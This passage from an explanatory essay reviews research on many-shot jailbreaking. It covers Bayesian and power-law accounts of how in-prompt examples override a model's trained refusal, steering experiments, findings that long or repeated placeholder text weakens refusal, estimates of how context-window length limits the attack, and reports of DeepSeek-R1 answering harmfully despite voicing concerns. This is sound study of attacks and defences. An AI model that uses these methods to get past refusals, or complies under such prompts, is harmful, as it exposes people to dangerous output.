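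They fitted their Bayesian curve to the results to estimate two quantities for each source. The first is the source's prior probability. The second is the probability that a model would assign to the correct next symbol if it gave that source a probability of 1, which measures how well the model can still predict the source's output. If fine-tuning affects only the prior, the second quantity should not fall, however much the model is fine-tuned.

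Light fine-tuning mainly moved the prior. Once fine-tuning passed a threshold, the prior suddenly concentrated on the favoured source, and larger models had higher thresholds. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged what the models knew about the suppressed sources, so examples could no longer fully restore the old behaviour. It's less clear how this damage depends on model size. According to the paper's main text, the models' knowledge changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size, but according to a figure caption, the suppression was slower in larger models.

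Arora and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The preferred text came from the favoured source and the rejected text from one of the other four. DPO changed the models' knowledge more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and it made correct symbols from the favoured source less probable. This can happen because DPO rewards only a higher ratio between the probabilities of the two texts. If the preferred text falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.1%, the ratio rises from 1 to 50 even though both texts have become less likely.

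So training can do more than move a prior, at least in these models. But the estimates are least reliable for the post-trained models, which matter most here. The Bayesian curve's average error rose from 0.028 before post-training to 0.070 after fine-tuning and 0.085 after DPO, and the other formulas' fits worsened by similar amounts. When a curve fits poorly, its constants are weaker evidence of what has changed inside the model.

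Removing a model's knowledge of unwanted behaviour is a poor remedy for many-shot jailbreaking. Harmful and harmless answers about chemistry draw on overlapping knowledge, so a chat model that had lost the knowledge needed for harmful answers would be less useful.

The experiment also left out the training most likely to help, which would show the models a run of suppressed examples followed by the favoured behaviour. The fine-tuning text came entirely from the favoured source, and each DPO prompt was a single start token. The results from these small models therefore can't show whether a model could learn to disregard suppressed examples. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama on essentially such sequences, and their curves flattened.

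### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues tested whether their findings extended to a real chat model by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model on the same harmful requests, personality questions and reasoning tasks. According to the fitted curves, Instruct had lower priors for the harmful requests and all three malevolent personality traits. But with enough examples, the posterior probability of these behaviours approached its maximum in both models.

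The researchers concluded that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". They suggested this might be because developers use so little computation for it compared with pretraining. That would match the results from their small models, in which light fine-tuning mostly changed the prior.

The formula guarantees that the posterior rises to its maximum, so the rise is weaker evidence than it looks. When fitting the curve, the researchers required an example to be more probable under its own task than under others. Each example therefore raises the posterior for its own task, and with enough examples the posterior has to approach 100%. The data determine only how soon this happens. If a model's compliance rate never rose above some limit, the fitted posterior would still approach 100%, and another constant in the formula would account for the shortfall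 in compliance.

The raw probabilities are also weak evidence that instruction tuning changed more than the prior. The Instruct model generally learned better from examples than the base model did, but not on the harmful requests. A lower prior would delay learning on those requests without reducing the level it eventually reached. If the difference persisted after the posterior had saturated, instruction tuning must have changed something besides the prior.

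Arora and colleagues say that language models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but they don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian learners. They note that non-Bayesian formulas fit equally well.

Wolf and colleagues suggest instead that training may lower the prior but make each piece of evidence count for more. When they repeated their Llama 2 experiment on a model without alignment training, their estimate of β, the evidence per sentence for the ill-behaved component, was about a fifth of the chat model's. This held for both behaviours they tested, agreeableness and hostility to immigration.

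The number of sentences needed to give the two components equal weight is roughly ln(1/λ) / β, where λ is the ill-behaved component's prior weight. Suppose training cuts λ from one in a hundred to one in ten billion, which raises ln(1/λ) from 4.6 to 23. If β also rises from 1 to 5, the number of sentences stays at 4.6. Training would have made the bad behaviour a hundred million times less likely at the start, but a well-chosen prompt would need no more sentences than before to elicit it.

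One intuitive explanation is that safety training sharpens the contrast between harmful and harmless text, so a few harmful sentences may be stronger evidence of which kind of text comes next. Wolf and colleagues present this as an open conjecture, and their estimates use fine-tuned copies of the model as stand-ins for the theory's components. If they are right, post-training changes the effect of examples in the attacker's favour.

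### Testing the evidence account by steering a model

If examples work as evidence, changing the prior should shift the log-odds of a behaviour by the same amount whether the prompt contains two examples or a hundred. Bigelow and colleagues tested this with activation steering, which directly alters a model's internal activity.

For each personality trait, they averaged the model's internal activity over answers that fitted the trait and over answers that didn't. The difference between the averages gives a direction. They then added a multiple of it, m, to the activity in one layer while the model answered new questions. Their hypothesis was that this would act like a change in the prior:

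ln(P / (1 − P)) = a m + b + γ n^(1−α)

This is their earlier S-shaped curve with one extra term, a m, where a measures the effect of one unit of steering. The number of examples, n, and the strength of steering appear in separate terms, so steering should move the curve sideways without changing how much evidence the examples supply. The model becomes more likely than not to show the trait at

n* = (−(a m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

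In a hypothetical case with b = −10, γ = 0.707 and α = 0.5, this point comes at 200 examples. Steering that adds 5 to the log-odds lowers it to 50 examples, and steering that subtracts 5 raises it to 450.

The experiments covered 33 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths of up to 128 examples, with 100 random example sets per combination. As predicted, steering towards a trait moved the curve to the left, and steering away from it moved the curve to the right. The predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which took on the traits after only a few examples, the formula's predicted trait probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones.

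The best support for the evidence account is that one pair of values for γ and α fitted the curves at every steering strength. If steering had changed how the model interpreted the examples, the curves would have differed in shape as well as position. A preference for the word "yes" can't explain the shift either, because "yes" matched the trait for only half the statements.

Still, the result can't show that the model represents anything like a prior belief, because any constant push towards an answer would add a fixed amount to the log-odds. The pattern also failed under very strong steering, which drove the answers towards 50% even after many examples. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on Microsoft's small phi-4-mini-instruct.

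These experiments also didn't test refusal. A model that answers "no" when asked whether it would make a callous remark is describing a character, and getting it to answer "yes" differs from getting it to write dangerous instructions. The experiments also used steering, which is not the same as training. They show that one kind of internal change can act like a changed prior, which makes it more plausible that post-training does the same but doesn't establish it.

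Examples in the prompt can also override harmless learned behavior. Bigelow and colleagues used a test from *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) in which the labels on financial sentences are swapped. With enough examples, the model stopped using the usual meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The formula also predicted the effect of steering between the normal and swapped labels.

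A model learns the usual meaning of "positive" from vast amounts of ordinary text, and no developer trains it to refuse to use the word differently. If examples in the prompt can override that meaning, then refusal isn't the only learned behavior they can override. Users sometimes want this flexibility, for instance when a company uses a familiar word in an unusual way.

### Whether long prompts simply weaken refusal

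Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and that the length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples. These findings conflict with the evidence account, which implies that the content of the examples should matter, because a harmless answer is no evidence that the assistant will give harmful ones.

Further controls tested which properties of the text mattered by replacing the dialogues with continuous prose, with meaningless "lorem ipsum"-style placeholder text, or with a single example repeated until it filled the prompt. In the Llama models, placeholder text was at least as effective as a varied set of harmful examples, and repeating one example was consistently more effective. Ordinary prose also did better than harmful dialogues in several models. Placeholder text contains no information about how an assistant responds to harmful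 requests, so it can't have worked by giving the model evidence of compliance.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability comes mainly from the way models process long text. They also suggested that long runs of questions and answers make a model more inclined to respond, whatever the content. As prompts got longer, the attack's success fell and then rose again, which is hard to explain if evidence only accumulates. The researchers linked the fall to earlier findings that models use the middle of a long prompt less well than its beginning and end.

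Length can't explain the main many-shot results, though. Claude 2.0 still refused after a long run of examples on one unrelated topic but complied after a run on several topics. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, 128 short personality questions changed Llama 3.1's answers almost completely while filling only a small part of its context window. Liu and colleagues found that bad advice lost its effect when the same text appeared as documents instead of example exchanges.

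The controls also kept the instruction to play a malicious role. That instruction may have supplied the evidence for harmful behaviour, while the long text weakened whatever was holding the behaviour back. Repeating the controls with meaningless and harmless text under a safe instruction would show whether length alone has this effect.

A comparison with the base model suggests that two processes are involved. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful answers after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as the evidence account predicts. After instruction tuning, it gave more harmful answers after the harmless examples.

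Refusal may therefore be partly a skill that models have learned mainly on short prompts and that doesn't fully carry over to long ones. If refusal is just a prior, only relevant evidence should outweigh it, so a filter that looks for harmful examples would catch the attack. If any long text weakens refusal, that filter would miss part of the problem, but training on many kinds of long prompts might fix it. In that case, there would be no theoretical reason to expect every trained refusal to fail.

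### How far the evidence can accumulate

Every context window is finite, so no prompt can supply unlimited evidence. The argument therefore holds only if an attacker can fit enough evidence into the window to overcome the prior. That depends on how low training can push the prior and how much evidence each new example adds.

The table uses two of the invented cases from the discussion of theories. In one, every example adds 0.05 to the log-odds of compliance. In the other, the total increase in log-odds is 0.707 times the square root of the number of examples, so later examples add less. Each example takes up 340 tokens. The last two columns give the highest starting probability of compliance that would keep the final probability below 1% when examples fill the whole context window.

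| Context window | Examples that fit | Starting probability, constant evidence | Starting probability, declining evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 11 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 376 | 1 in 14 billion | 1 in 90 million |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 2,941 | about 1 in 10^66 | about 1 in 10^19 |

A finite context window can protect a model, but the protection weakens quickly as windows grow. It also depends heavily on how fast the effect of each added example shrinks, which nobody has measured for harmful requests at these lengths. Wolf and colleagues also describe limited prompt length as a possible safeguard in theory, since it takes a longer prompt to misalign a better-aligned model.

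They also proved, under their assumptions, how much two common defences add to the length of text an attacker needs. If the developer puts well-behaved text at the start of every prompt, the attacker's text must grow roughly in proportion to the length of that text. In a test on the Llama 2 13B chat model, a standard aligning prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. The other defence samples N answers and keeps the best-behaved one, which adds only ln(N)/β sentences. Going from one answer to a thousand therefore adds about 6.9/β sentences, the same as making λ a thousand times smaller.

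These results treat the developer's text as a sample of good behaviour that offsets bad behaviour sentence by sentence. The proof therefore doesn't cover a defence like Anthropic's written warning, which probably worked by changing what the examples were evidence of.

The floor in the power law, K, could also limit the attack. If the NLL measured only whether a model complied, a K of 4.6 would keep compliance below 1% however many examples the attacker used. The floors fitted to long harmful answers mostly reflect wording, so they don't show whether compliance has such a limit. But Claude 2.0's rising response rates showed no sign of a floor near 4.6.

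Finally, models may stop using the examples properly in very long prompts, as many did near the end of the context window in Arora and colleagues' tests. Evidence would then stop accumulating before the window is full. But Kim and colleagues saw attack success rise again near the maximum length, so a model may lose its ability to refuse before it loses its ability to comply. Developers therefore can't rely on this deterioration as a safeguard.

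### The link with in-context learning

The philosopher Raphaël Millière made a broader version of the argument in *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), five months before Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking. He argues that jailbreaks exploit the same ability to learn from a prompt that makes language models useful. The alignment problem would then be "intrinsically difficult to solve without severely undermining their capabilities".

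Millière explains many-shot jailbreaking by comparing in-context learning to fine-tuning. Theoretical work on small transformers suggests that a model can treat the examples in a prompt as a temporary training set, reducing its error on them as it processes the text, without changing its weights. Researchers call this mesa-optimisation, meaning optimisation inside a trained model. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs can undo a model's safety training, so he expects similar examples in a prompt to make a model "unlearn" its alignment for the length of the conversation.

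Millière also predicted that longer context windows would make the problem worse. They leave room for more detailed safety instructions but also for longer attacks, and he expected that better initial alignment would only increase the length of prompt an attack needed. Anthropic's results on Claude 2.0 fit this prediction well. On regulation, Millière concluded that keeping a model's weights private does less to prevent misuse if users can achieve much the same effect as fine-tuning through a long prompt.

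The comparison with fine-tuning explains why examples of compliance work, and it does not require the model to perform Bayesian updates. Millière acknowledges that much of the research supporting the comparison uses toy models and simplifying assumptions. The comparison also makes Kim and colleagues' results with meaningless text harder to explain, because that text contains no harmful answers for the model to learn from.

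His claim about the trade-off with usefulness goes further than the evidence. A useful model has to learn new labels, formats and procedures from examples, but it doesn't have to learn from them whether to comply with harmful requests. In principle, training could block the second kind of learning without affecting the first. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned Llama resisted the attack but could still learn a simple code from examples, which is some evidence that resistance need not severely damage in-context learning.

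### What else refusal might be

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025), a later paper, puts less weight on in-context learning and more on conflicts between the goals of training. Millière argues that post-training gives models shallow dispositions to respond to certain kinds of prompt in certain ways. When a prompt sets helpfulness against harmlessness, the model's response depends on which disposition the wording activates more strongly. People can also fall for this kind of manipulation, but given time they can weigh the competing obligations.

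He calls this alignment shallow for two reasons. Post-training leaves harmful abilities in place and only makes them harder to reach, in part by changing the first few words of a reply. Post-training also teaches the model how to respond to particular kinds of prompt, and this training carries over to similar prompts but not to unfamiliar attacks. Developers therefore have to keep patching weaknesses as people discover them.

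Millière's account supports the weak reading but not the strong one. A disposition to refuse can be narrow without being a single starting probability. On his account, a model trained on many-shot attacks could learn real resistance to them and still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack. This fits the nearly flat curves on Llama better than the claim that training can only move a prior.

Millière doubts that reasoning models solve the problem. He describes cases where DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, raised safety concerns in its written reasoning but still gave a harmful answer. In his view, proper deliberation would require a model to notice when norms conflict, judge how much each one matters in the situation, resolve the conflict on principle, and act on its conclusion. His evidence is selected transcripts from one model that has long since been surpassed, so it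 shows that this failure can happen but not how often. OpenAI's tests on o1-preview and o1-mini were more encouraging where the rules were clear, though extra reasoning didn't noticeably help with ambiguous requests for misuse.

Research on models' internal activity gives another reason to doubt that refusal is a single quantity. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites 2025 work that distinguished a harmfulness signal at the request's tokens from a refusal signal at the tokens that follow. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal still marked the request as harmful. The paper also cites other studies that found several independent directions in a model's activity that affect refusal.

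A defender of the strong reading could reply that a harmful assistant might recognise a harmful request and still answer it. On that view, the examples change only the model's estimate of which assistant is speaking. But if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, training could strengthen the connection between them, which would be more than a change in the starting probability. Many-shot prompts may also change the judgement of harm itself, since Chen and colleagues found that harmful examples moved a model's internal activity towards the region typical of harmless prompts.

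The nearly flat curves on Llama are the most direct evidence against the strong reading, because they show that training changed the effect of the examples themselves. They don't show whether that resistance lasts in prompts much longer than those used in training. A stronger test would fine-tune a model on short and medium-length attacks, then measure its probability of complying after hundreds or thousands of examples, with harmless text of the same length as a control. If compliance stayed flat at those lengths, the strong reading would be wrong for that model. If compliance began to rise again after the harmful examples but not after the harmless text, the training would only have increased the number of examples needed to overcome refusal.
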